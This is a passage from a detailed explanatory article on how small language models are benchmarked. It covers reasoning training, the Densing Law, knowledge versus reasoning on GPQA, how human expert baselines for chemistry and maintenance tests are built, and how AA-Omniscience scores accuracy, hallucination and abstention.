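Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is another reason. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation, and training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length, and reported that o1's scores rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77.3%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning. Qwen lists larger-scale reinforcement learning among the main improvements in Qwen3.5, but does not report how much of the gain came from it.

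Long reasoning also helps by itself once a model has learned to use it. Qwen3-8B scores 39.3% without thinking and 62.0% with it. For the updated Qwen3-4B, the difference is only 3.8 points, perhaps because the version without a thinking mode had also learned to work through problems in its answer. Longer responses are not always more accurate, though. *D-COT* raised Qwen3-8B's score from 43% to about 53% with training that cut the average response from 5,875 tokens to under 2,800. Most of this gain came from more responses reaching an answer. If missing answers are scored as blind guesses, the gain falls to three or four points.

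### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly models do more with the same number of parameters. They define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{effective}}}{N_{\text{actual}}}$$

The effective size is the number of parameters that a model built with a fixed reference recipe would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model.

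To estimate effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models with between 5 million and 828 million parameters. They then fitted the equation

$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answers. A second, S-shaped curve converts the loss into a test score. Working backwards through both curves, with *D* fixed at one trillion tokens, converts any model's score into an effective size.

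They applied this to 29 open models released since early 2023, using the pretrained versions without post-training. The five tests were MMLU and four tests of logic, mathematics and coding. The highest density reached at each date grew exponentially, by about 0.73% a day. That gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.0073, or 95 days, and the headline figure is 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an updated figure of about 3.5 months, which means the parameters needed for a given score fall by a factor of 11 in a year. However, it finds no such trend on its test of rare facts, which a later section covers.

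Qwen's GPQA scores allow a rough check of the law. The largest Qwen3 model scored 71.1% in spring 2025, and about ten months later Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2%. Over ten months, the law predicts a sevenfold reduction in the parameters needed for the same score. Starting from the older model's 235 billion total parameters, that gives about 32 billion, far more than Qwen3.5-4B has. But the older model uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, and starting from that count the law predicts about 3 billion, close to Qwen3.5-4B's 4 billion.

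The law has several weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues caution that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models, and that some developers tune their models to popular tests. If that tuning has become more common, it explains part of the measured growth. The effective sizes are also extrapolated, because the largest model in the first fit has under a billion parameters. The reference models use the training data of MiniCPM, a model family from the same team, according to Tsinghua University's announcement of the research. The result may still be right, but an independent reference family would make it more convincing.

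The law also does little to explain the rise on GPQA, because it covers models before post-training, while much of the GPQA gain comes from post-training and thinking. Xiao and colleagues found that most models made by pruning or distillation had a lower density than the larger model they came from. They suspect that developers had not trained those models for long enough. Distillation can still produce a good small model with little compute, but their results give no reason to think it drives the trend.

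*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best open model a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis' combined index in 24 months, doubling every 10.7 months. This is consistent with the Densing Law, which measures how quickly parameter counts halve, not how quickly scores double.

### How much of GPQA is knowledge

A GPQA question usually requires specialist facts and several steps of reasoning from them. The non-experts' low score suggests that looking things up is not enough, although they may also have failed because they did not know what to search for.

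The results by subject suggest that derivation matters a lot, at least in physics. o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) also found that reasoning models gained a lot from step-by-step solutions in physics but lagged in chemistry and biology. They wrote the most on chemistry questions but were still less accurate there than in physics. Physics problems more often follow from a few general laws, while chemistry and biology depend more on particular facts about substances and organisms. The biology result is weak evidence because Diamond has only 19 biology questions, which puts the standard error above 10 points.

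Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, separated knowledge from reasoning directly in small models. They had a model extract the general facts from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, on each question, leaving out anything specific to the question. They then tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with these facts placed before the question. They also trained both models on several hundred thousand worked solutions to mathematics problems, which taught long reasoning without adding science. The table gives GPQA scores, probably on the set of 448 questions.

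| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3 | 28.1 |
| After reasoning training on mathematics | 39.5 | 36.2 |
| Original model, with facts supplied | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| After reasoning training, with facts supplied | 53.5 | 53.8 |

Supplying the facts raised Qwen's score by 12 points and Llama's by 15, while reasoning training raised them by 4 and 8. Together the two added slightly more than the sum of their separate gains, so neither replaced the other. But the facts came from a strong model's solution, and knowing which facts matter is often a large part of solving the problem. Li and colleagues found no leaked answers in the 300 reasoning traces they checked by hand, but they still treat the gain from supplied facts as an upper bound.

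The mathematics training probably worked partly by helping the models recall science they had already stored. Li and colleagues wrote questions about the facts that appeared in the trained Qwen model's reasoning. The original model answered 72.3% of them and the trained model 73.0%, so the training had added almost none of this knowledge. Yet the original model scored 4.6 points higher on MMLU-Pro when given these facts than when given the facts from its own reasoning. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that thinking recovers facts a model has stored but fails to recall directly.

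Better reasoning seems to help less with plain factual questions. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling GPT-OSS-20B to "think step-by-step" improved its recall by only 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on a similar test. The model already reasoned before answering, so these gains reflect only the added instruction, not the full effect of reasoning.

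Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) make a stronger claim in *IsoSci*, that 91.3% of the gains from reasoning depend on knowledge. They built 144 pairs of science problems that need the same steps but different facts. For example, one problem is to find the pressure of a gas and its partner is to find the acidity of a solution, and both require recalling a formula, inserting the values and calculating. They argue that if reasoning improved the steps themselves, it should help on both problems of a pair. Across five comparisons of a reasoning model or mode with a standard one, 63 of the 69 pairs with any gain (91.3%) had it on only one problem.

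That conclusion does not follow, because chance would produce almost the same pattern. Qwen3-32B solved 21 of the 288 problems only with thinking on and 20 only with thinking off, so thinking made almost no net difference. Two pairs contained two of the 21 gains each, whereas fewer than one pair would have done so on average if the gains had fallen on problems at random.

The study also reports that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA Diamond but lost to it by 24.7 points on the new problems. The study's limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may have contributed to that loss, since 23% of all requests returned no valid response and reasoning models generate the longest responses. Under the same limit, Qwen3-32B with thinking scored 29.8% on Diamond, far below the 55.9% that its developer reports for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

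Memorisation could also raise GPQA scores, because the test has been public since 2023. *VeRA* (2026) reports that 16 large models averaged 79.4% on 871 reworked versions of the Diamond questions and 79.3% on the originals. This suggests that the models do not depend on the exact wording. But language models checked the new answers, the paper does not present this comparison as a test of familiarity with the questions, and none of the 16 was a small open-weight model.

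The answer choices also help. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct choice without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 34% on SuperGPQA, a larger test modelled on GPQA, where guessing gives 10%. GPQA has safeguards against such shortcuts, so they probably affect its scores less. But a model can still often eliminate choices by checking them against the conditions in the question. The same Qwen3.5 models do far worse on AA-Omniscience, a test of unaided recall covered in a later section.

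## Who the human experts were in chemistry and machine maintenance

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine maintenance practitioners the same 40 questions about faults in building equipment, and they scored between 25.0% and 67.5%. A small model that gets 57.5% on such questions would have beaten eight of them and lost to the ninth, so whether it trails "the experts" depends on who counts as an expert. The expert figures for GPQA Diamond differ by up to 16 points for similar reasons, and two of the three medical figures describe people who never took the test. DiagnosticIQ and ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark, both tested their own human panels, so we can look more closely at who their experts were.

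### The chemists in ChemBench

ChemBench has 2,788 questions, from basic knowledge to difficult problems, in subjects such as organic and analytical chemistry. Kevin Jablonka's team at the University of Jena published it in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, along with a comparison between language models and 19 chemists. Körner's *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* describes the chemists as experienced experts. Before the journal publication, Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* covered the preprint and reported that the models beat the chemists in every topic area. Those models were of GPT-4's generation and their scores are out of date, but the conditions under which the chemists worked are still informative.

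For part of the study, the chemists could use Google and chemistry software, while the models had to answer from memory. This favoured the chemists, so they were harder to beat than they would have been in a closed-book comparison. It also makes the human score harder to interpret, because the score reflects skill at searching as well as knowledge of chemistry. The team also tested two AI agents with access to tools, and both did worse than the best models without tools. Subtracting a fixed amount from a score would therefore not correct for access to references.

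The chemists sometimes admitted they could not answer with certainty. The best models tended to answer confidently even when they were wrong, particularly on questions about NMR spectra, which chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. A plain accuracy score gives no credit for admitting doubt. On a four-choice test, someone who leaves one question in ten blank scores 2.5 percentage points lower, on average, than someone with the same knowledge who guesses on those questions. Instructions about guessing can therefore change an expert baseline by a few points.

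On a test this broad, most chemists also have to answer questions outside their own specialty, while a language model has trained on text from every specialty. It is therefore probably easier for a model to beat a chemist's average score across the whole field than to beat the right specialist on each question. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) reports that leading models did well on ChemBench overall but remained weak on some basic tasks and on specialised knowledge.

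Newer chemistry tests give very different expert scores. In *ChemInsight* (2026), human experts scored 36.3% on the main measure of accuracy, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.8%. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) had five faculty members and three PhD or postdoctoral researchers, all chemists, answer 600 questions about why a pictured molecule or reaction behaves as it does. On 94.0% of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the answer marked correct, so their average score was at least 58.7%. The best of twelve models scored 78.6% on the full set of 1,180 questions. An expert score applies to one group of people on one set of questions and does not carry over to another test in the same field.

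### The nine practitioners in DiagnosticIQ

Large buildings use automatic rules to detect faults in equipment such as air handling units, chillers and pumps. For example, a rule may raise an alert when a chiller is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kW for three hours. A technician then has to work out why. The cause is probably an oil heater, which keeps running while the chiller is off. De Silva and colleagues turned 118 such rules, written by engineers, into 6,690 multiple-choice questions.

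The nine practitioners came from the research team's own network, and most worked in operations or monitoring. Each answered 40 four-choice questions in one session, without outside resources, and their mean score was 45.0%. The engineers who wrote the rules had 10 to 15 years of experience and held professional certifications that none of the nine had.

The experience people reported did not predict their scores. The six who claimed "some experience" with reliability and engineering averaged 43.3%, while the three who claimed only "basic familiarity" averaged 48.3%. The top scorer was in the "basic familiarity" group, and the bottom scorer had worked with chillers. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the test requires specialist knowledge that people do not pick up just by working with the equipment.

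Some of the questions may also be faulty. On 12 of the 40, none of the nine practitioners chose the marked answer, although the rule authors had rated all 12 as entry-level. If all nine had guessed blindly, they would all have missed each four-choice question 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹), or about 3 questions in 40. The practitioners must therefore have shared a preference for some other answer on many of the 12. They may have had the same misconception, or the marked answer may have been debatable.

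Other parts of the test show signs of the second problem. A program picked the wrong choices from other rules, and one sample question offers both "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt". In another, about a pump, the marked answer is a faulty pressure sensor, but an expert who reviewed a model's explanation of the question thought the rule was meant to detect a motor drive stuck at one speed, which was not among the choices.

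The 12 questions greatly affect the expert score. On the other 28, the practitioners averaged 64.3%, and the best of them got 27 right. But dropping all 12 would remove too many, because at least 25 of the 29 models tested chose the marked answer on four of the 12. De Silva and colleagues noticed that the correct choice on the questions that models found easy often shares vocabulary with the alert. A simple program that picks the choice closest in meaning to the question gets 41% of the full test right, slightly below the practitioners' mean. The leading models rely on such clues much less. Replacing the shared words with placeholders lowered the scores of four of them by an average of 2.1 points. Small models may rely on the clues more, but that check did not include them.

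No certified specialist has taken the test, so it is unknown how one would score. De Silva and colleagues accept this and claim only that leading models outscore practitioners like those on their panel.

### Small models on the same kind of question

All 40 questions asked for the most likely cause or action, as do 5,180 questions in the full test. The rest of the test asks which choice does *not* fit, and most models score higher on those questions. The table compares three small models with the practitioners, first on the type of question the practitioners answered and then on the headline score, which covers both types and gives each kind of equipment equal weight.

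| | Same question type (%) | Headline score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3 | 38.7 |
| Mean of the nine practitioners, 40 questions | 45.0 | not tested |

Qwen3-8B's headline score is just above the practitioners' mean, but the comparison is wrong because that score includes easier questions the practitioners never saw. On the type of question they did answer, the model scored 5 points below their mean.

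The instructions also differed, since the practitioners had to identify the choice that fits best, while the models' prompt asked for "the correct option(s)". Qwen3-8B returned 1.4 options per question on average, although only one was right. Granite returned 1.0. In a harder version with ten choices, Qwen3-8B returned 2.4 options on average and scored 7.1% on questions of this type, below the 10% expected from blind guessing. Part of Qwen3-8B's deficit therefore probably comes from misunderstanding the answer format.

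Another experiment in the same study supports this. De Silva and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B separate fields for its reasoning and its answer, and it scored 61.6% before any further training, compared with 46.2% on the main leaderboard. The gain may come from the reasoning, from clearer answers, or from both, but the change of format moved the model from roughly the average practitioner's score to well above it.

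### What 40 questions can establish

A model that performs at Granite's rate would be expected to get 23 of the 40 questions right. The standard error of that score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.575 \times 0.425}{40}} \approx 0.078$$

and the 95% confidence interval is 57.5% ± 1.96 × 7.8 points, or about 42% to 73%. It contains both the practitioners' mean of 45.0% and the best practitioner's 67.5%. So the model would be above the average practitioner, below the best one, and statistically inseparable from both.

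De Silva and colleagues ran all 29 models on the 40 questions, and the models scored between 25% and 80%. Six models scored significantly above the practitioners' mean, and none scored significantly above the best practitioner. The threshold for significance was high because the researchers corrected for testing 29 models at once. Applying their test shows that a model needed 28 right answers to score significantly above the practitioners' mean. The best practitioner got 27, so would not have met that threshold either.

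The test also treats the mean of 45.0% as exact, although it comes from only nine people. Their scores have a standard deviation of 12.7 points, so the standard error of the mean is 12.7 / √9 ≈ 4.2 points. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for the average of similar practitioners runs from about 35% to 55%. Llama 3.1 8B's 34.3% is just below that range, and Qwen3-8B's 39.8% is well inside it.

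People and models answered the same questions, so a paired analysis comparing them question by question would reduce the uncertainty somewhat. Adding more questions would help most. A test needs nearly 200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead over a fixed expert score of 45%. It also needs more experts, because extra questions cannot show whether nine volunteers from one network are typical of their profession.

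### One panel, several expert scores

Researchers can turn a panel's test answers into an expert score in several ways. The table shows the maintenance practitioners' scores under four of them.

| Definition of the expert score | Maintenance practitioners (%) |
|---|---|
| Average person | 45.0 |
| Majority vote | At least 47.5 |
| Best person | 67.5 |
| Share of questions that anyone got right | 70.0 |

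Voting may have helped the maintenance practitioners very little, because they often agreed on the same wrong answer. It works better when people make different mistakes, which the others can outvote. The eight chemists in Chen and colleagues' study would have scored at least 94.0% by majority vote, more than 15 points above the strongest model tested.

The best person's score is partly luck. If nine people each had a 45% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, the highest score among them would average about 57%. The best practitioner scored higher than that, at 67.5%, so some of the lead is probably real, but the same person would likely score lower on a second test. Larger panels also tend to have higher best scores, even if their members are no more expert.

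*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing AI experiments, uses an even higher human baseline. At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the baseline for that task. The combined baseline can exceed any individual expert's score, since different experts may be best at different tasks. The equivalent in the maintenance test is the 70% of questions that at least one practitioner got right.

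The average expert is the fairest comparison for judging whether a small model knows as much as a typical specialist, because the model also answers alone. The best expert or a vote among the experts is more relevant to someone who could consult a top specialist or a whole team instead. Reporting the average with the range is useful for both purposes.

The average still depends on how researchers match people to questions. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments, gave its experts tasks in their own domains and subdomains. GPQA's question checkers also worked in their own fields. This matching raises the expert score, because each specialist answers only questions in the area they know best. A model has to answer every question, and no single person could reach the group's score by doing the same.

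### The estimated expert score for MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* introduced the most widely used knowledge test of the past few years, with questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% rather than measuring it. They used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile where an exam's results were available, and made what they call "an educated guess" where they were not.

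This number represents someone in the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law, accounting and every other subject at once. No such person exists, so it is closer to the score of a group with a top candidate for each subject. The estimate is also a guess, with no data from which to calculate a margin of error, so a model that scores 88% might be below or above expert level.

The same paper does report a measured score for crowdworkers without specialist training. They got 34.5%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral, with 70.7%, is 19 points below the estimated expert score and 36 points above the crowdworkers' score. A press release could make the model look weak or strong by citing only one of these comparisons. The expert estimate was reasonable in 2020, when the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, too far below it for an error of several points to matter.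 It is much less useful for judging models that come close to it.

### What reviews of human baselines found

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models. They drew on research into AI evaluation and on measurement theory, the study of how well tests measure abilities, to recommend how to design, run and report a baseline. They then assessed each baseline against a checklist of these recommendations. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. They believe claims of "superhuman" performance often rest on such baselines.

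Human baselines are often missing or poorly documented in a neighbouring field, tests with questions about images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduce such tests and found no human baseline in 52. Of the other 49 papers, 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. As Kang and colleagues point out, poor documentation does not prove that a study was careless, but it leaves readers unable to tell which studies were careful.

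Test conditions also affected how well people scored. People who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right, with two choices per question. Those who read the question first and had unlimited time to look got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people in the first condition and 6 beat those in the second. Two of those six were small open-weight models, the image-reading versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The participants were mostly members of the public recruited online, and the tests require perception more than specialist knowledge, but the results show that changing the conditions for people can reverse the outcome for seven of the 20 models.

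Pay may also affect human scores. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked at the human scores for several older language tests. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was lowest on a reading test where the best systems had outscored people. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of that lead, though they had no experiment to confirm it. They also found that people had often answered only a sample of the questions given to the systems, in one case 3%. *TasteVal*, by contrast, paid experts to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field before they began.

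McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a standard for reporting such details. They wrote it for AI developers who test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its items on human baselines would suit any knowledge test. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the number of participants and their qualifications, including the exact field of any "experts"
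- their scores, in a form comparable with the model's
- the time they had and the resources they could use

For full marks, a report must also describe how the developers recruited and motivated participants, how long a typical question took, how uncertain the human score is, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Following Wei and colleagues, McCaslin and colleagues recommend using a power calculation to work out in advance how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

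DiagnosticIQ does well by this standard. It reports how the panel was recruited, the experts' self-reported experience, every individual score and the ban on outside resources, although it gives no time limit and doesn't mention payment. These details let outsiders find the problems with its human score. OpenAI's 70% expert score on GPQA Diamond looks more solid only because OpenAI published little about its experts.

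### When a rough baseline is enough

Good human panels are expensive, and a strict standard could lead test makers to leave out human scores altogether. Without those scores, readers would find it harder to judge a model's results, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether its level was cause for concern. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

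One of those expert scores was a poor match for the model's. On a test about solving problems in virology experiments, the experts had to select every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. Two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, both scored 59% when picking one answer, but 35% and 44% respectively when they had to select every correct one. The questions also changed slightly between the versions, but a mismatch of this kind could easily change a score by 15 to 24 points.

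Reed and colleagues are right that the expert scores make the chart more informative, provided readers know about the mismatch. A rough baseline is good enough when the gap is larger than the possible error in the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.3% on the maintenance questions, 33 points below the best practitioner, and no plausible correction for luck or answer format would remove all of that gap. Granite's 12.5-point lead over the average practitioner is much less secure, because a different group of nine practitioners could have scored high enough to erase most of it.

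When no human score is available, McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking a panel of specialists what score would matter, or comparing the model with a stronger one. Comparisons between models are cheaper and more precise, because both can answer thousands of questions under identical conditions. But they show only which model is ahead. If every model improves together, their absolute level can become worrying or impressive without changing the comparison.

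## AA-Omniscience, where small models must recall facts without choices

Qwen3.5-9B reaches the expert score on GPQA Diamond but answers only about one in seven questions correctly on AA-Omniscience. The AA-Omniscience questions have no answer choices and require little reasoning, so a model has to recall a specific fact or decline to answer. The test shows how far small models trail large ones on unaided recall, but it has no human score, so any comparison with experts has to rest on estimates.

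### How the test works

The testing company Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions. It took facts from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then rewrote or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on one document. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several answers were right, so the program changed the question to ask for the 2020 Privy Council case. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

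AA-Omniscience questions have short, exact answers. One question asks for the heating value of a ton of coal coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu. A response of "25" counts as partially correct, and "28.0" counts as incorrect. The model has no tools, and it is told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

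Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many leading laboratories to make sure that the final set was hard for these models. Low accuracy is therefore partly a result of this selection, and a score of 15% does not mean that a model knows 15% of what specialists know.

Most of the sources come from English-speaking countries, which may disadvantage models from Chinese developers. Contamination is less of a concern than on GPQA because Artificial Analysis keeps 90% of the original questions private.

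### Accuracy, hallucination rate and the index

The test produces three numbers. Out of *N* questions, let *c* be the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Then

$$A = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad H = \frac{i}{N-c}, \qquad \text{Index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{N}$$

*A* is the accuracy. *H* is the hallucination rate, the share of questions the model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering partially. The index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, so it runs from −100 to 100. Since *i* = *H*(*N* − *c*), it follows from the other two numbers:

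$$\text{Index} = 100 \times [A - H(1-A)]$$

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 14.7% and a hallucination rate of 82% for Qwen3.5-9B with thinking on. The formula gives 14.7 − 0.82 × 85.3 = −55.2, which is close to the published score of −56 and differs only because the 82% is rounded. For Qwen3.5-4B, with an accuracy of 12.8% and a hallucination rate of 80%, the formula gives 12.8 − 0.80 × 87.2 = −57.0, which matches the published score.

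Qwen3.5-9B's hallucination rate of 82% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it does not answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 15 right and 70 wrong, and it abstains or answers partially on the other 15. When it gives a full answer, it is right about one time in six.

If a model's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points on average, so answering raises its expected score on the index only when *q* is above one half. The instructions do not state this threshold, so a model that answers at 40% confidence loses points on average for following a different rule from the test's. The size of the penalty is also a choice, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. Under that rule, Qwen3.5-9B would score about −20.

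A model that abstains on every question scores 0 on the index, which is 56 points above Qwen3.5-9B. When the test came out, that strategy would have placed fourth among the 36 models tested. The index is useful for deciding which models' answers to trust, but accuracy is the better measure of how much a model can recall.

### Similar knowledge, different willingness to guess

The table compares models on the original version of the test. A tilde marks a figure calculated from the other two in its row.

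| | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 81 | ~−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | ~49 | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | ~−6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.7 | 82 | −56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.8 | 80 | −57 |
| Qwen3-4B, updated version | 12.7 | 84 | −61 |

Between the last two Qwen generations, the 4B model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by 0.1 points, well within sampling error, while its GPQA Diamond score rose by about 10 points. Training improved the model's reasoning but added almost nothing to what it could recall on AA-Omniscience. Its index on that test still rose by 4 points because it gave fewer wrong answers.

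Size made a little more difference. Qwen3.5-9B has more than twice the parameters of Qwen3.5-4B and scores 1.9 points higher, about three standard errors. The next section explains why the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store.

Claude 4.5 Haiku answers barely more questions correctly than Qwen3.5-9B, but its index is 50 points higher because it abstains far more often. GPT-5 guesses about as readily as the small Qwen models but answers more than twice as many questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size among open-weight models, but larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a small Nvidia model, had a higher index than some larger models. The link between size and accuracy is also loose. Jackson and colleagues describe the open-weight gpt-oss-120b as about as accurate as Haiku, which puts it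 close to Qwen3.5-9B, a model with less than a tenth as many parameters.

Scores from late 2026 come from a newer version of the benchmark and are not directly comparable with older ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could answer, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on version 1.1.

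Hallucination rates on the new version differ widely even among the strongest models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* by Artificial Analysis lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, while Artificial Analysis' November 2026 article on GPT-6.2 Astra gives 59% for that OpenAI model. Very small models can abstain too. LFM3-1.7B, just below the small class, has a rate of 8%, and on the older version Artificial Analysis measured 1% for MiniCPM5-1B and 12% for G9v3-3B. The tendency to guess therefore depends heavily on training and settings, and the Qwen models' 80% rates are not inevitable at their size.

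However, a model can reach a low rate by rarely answering, so a low rate is weak evidence of knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score (the new name for the index), with 67 points and 79% accuracy. These figures imply that it gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't get right. It leads because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it guesses fairly often on the rest.

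A single score can mislead because models with very different accuracy can get the same one. An accuracy of 20% with a hallucination rate of 27.5% gives −2, and so does an accuracy of 5% with a rate of about 7%. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, released in December 2026, scores −2, ahead of Qwen3.8 27B at −6 and the 36-billion-parameter K2 Horizon at −11. It has 15 billion total parameters, just outside the small class, and uses 2.77 billion for each token. Artificial Analysis, in its article on the release, calls knowledge "a relative strength", but the score alone does not establish that.

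The −2 and Qwen3.5-9B's −56 come from different sets of questions, and most of the difference between them probably comes from abstention, so it doesn't measure a difference in knowledge either. With its accuracy still at 14.7%, Qwen3.5-9B would reach an index of −2 if it abstained often enough to lower its hallucination rate from 82% to about 20%.

### The missing human score

AA-Omniscience has no human expert score. Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer, but they don't report testing this on experts. People reviewed questions and checked the grading model's decisions, which is different from answering the questions from memory.

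Some things still follow from the way the test is built. Suppose a specialist answers 70% of the questions on one topic and 2% on each of the other 41. If the topics are equal in size, the specialist's overall accuracy is

$$\frac{70 + 41 \times 2}{42} \approx 3.6\%$$

To match Qwen3.5-9B's 14.7%, this specialist would need to correctly answer about 13% of the questions on every unfamiliar topic, from programming libraries to case law. Few people could do that, so the small model would very probably answer more questions correctly than any one person across all 42 topics. But the specialist would easily beat the model on the index by declining to answer questions on unfamiliar topics, since 3.6% correct with no wrong answers gives an index of 3.6.

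Within a single field, a specialist probably outscores a small model, but nobody knows by how much. Many questions are about details that experts normally look up. Answering one sample question requires naming the county that contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. A lawyer could know the legal rule from that case and still not remember the county. An expert could plausibly recall 25% of the answers in one topic, which is 10 points above Qwen3.5-9B's average, or 80%, which is 65 points above it.

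The test makers chose questions that models found hard, and nobody removed the ones that experts found easy. If a panel of specialists ever takes the test, part of its lead over the models will come from how the questions were chosen.

SimpleQA, an earlier test of the same kind, also lacks a baseline for how well experts answer from memory. OpenAI released it in late 2024, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer. People answered some of them as a check on the questions, but they could search the web. Their agreement with the answer key is evidence that the questions are sound, but it does not show how many a person could answer from memory.

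*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found that the habits of SimpleQA's human question writers had led them to use a narrow range of source documents, and it offers a cleaned version for testing without tools. AA-Omniscience covers its topics by design, but it depends on GPT-5 to write good questions. An open-book check by specialists would show how many answers in its key are right. Claude Fable 5.2's 79% is some evidence that most of them are, since a model could hardly match that many answers from memory if most of the key were wrong.

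### Whether a wrong answer means the fact is missing

A model that gives the wrong county may still have stored the right one. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia facts to measure how common this is at different model sizes, and the table shows four of their models. A fact counts as recalled only if the model can answer questions about it in both directions. The last column gives the share of unknown facts that the model never encoded.

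| | Encoded (%) | Recalled without thinking (%) | Not known even with thinking (%) | Share of those never encoded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.5 | 85.6 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.8 | 68.1 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 54.7 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 16.2 | 25 |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main bottleneck. The figures support this for the strongest models, but missing facts are the larger problem for the 4B model. Even if it recalled everything it had encoded, it would know only 43% of the facts, far fewer than GPT-5 recalls directly. On ordinary questions, which ask about a fact in only one direction, missing facts probably account for an even larger share of errors.

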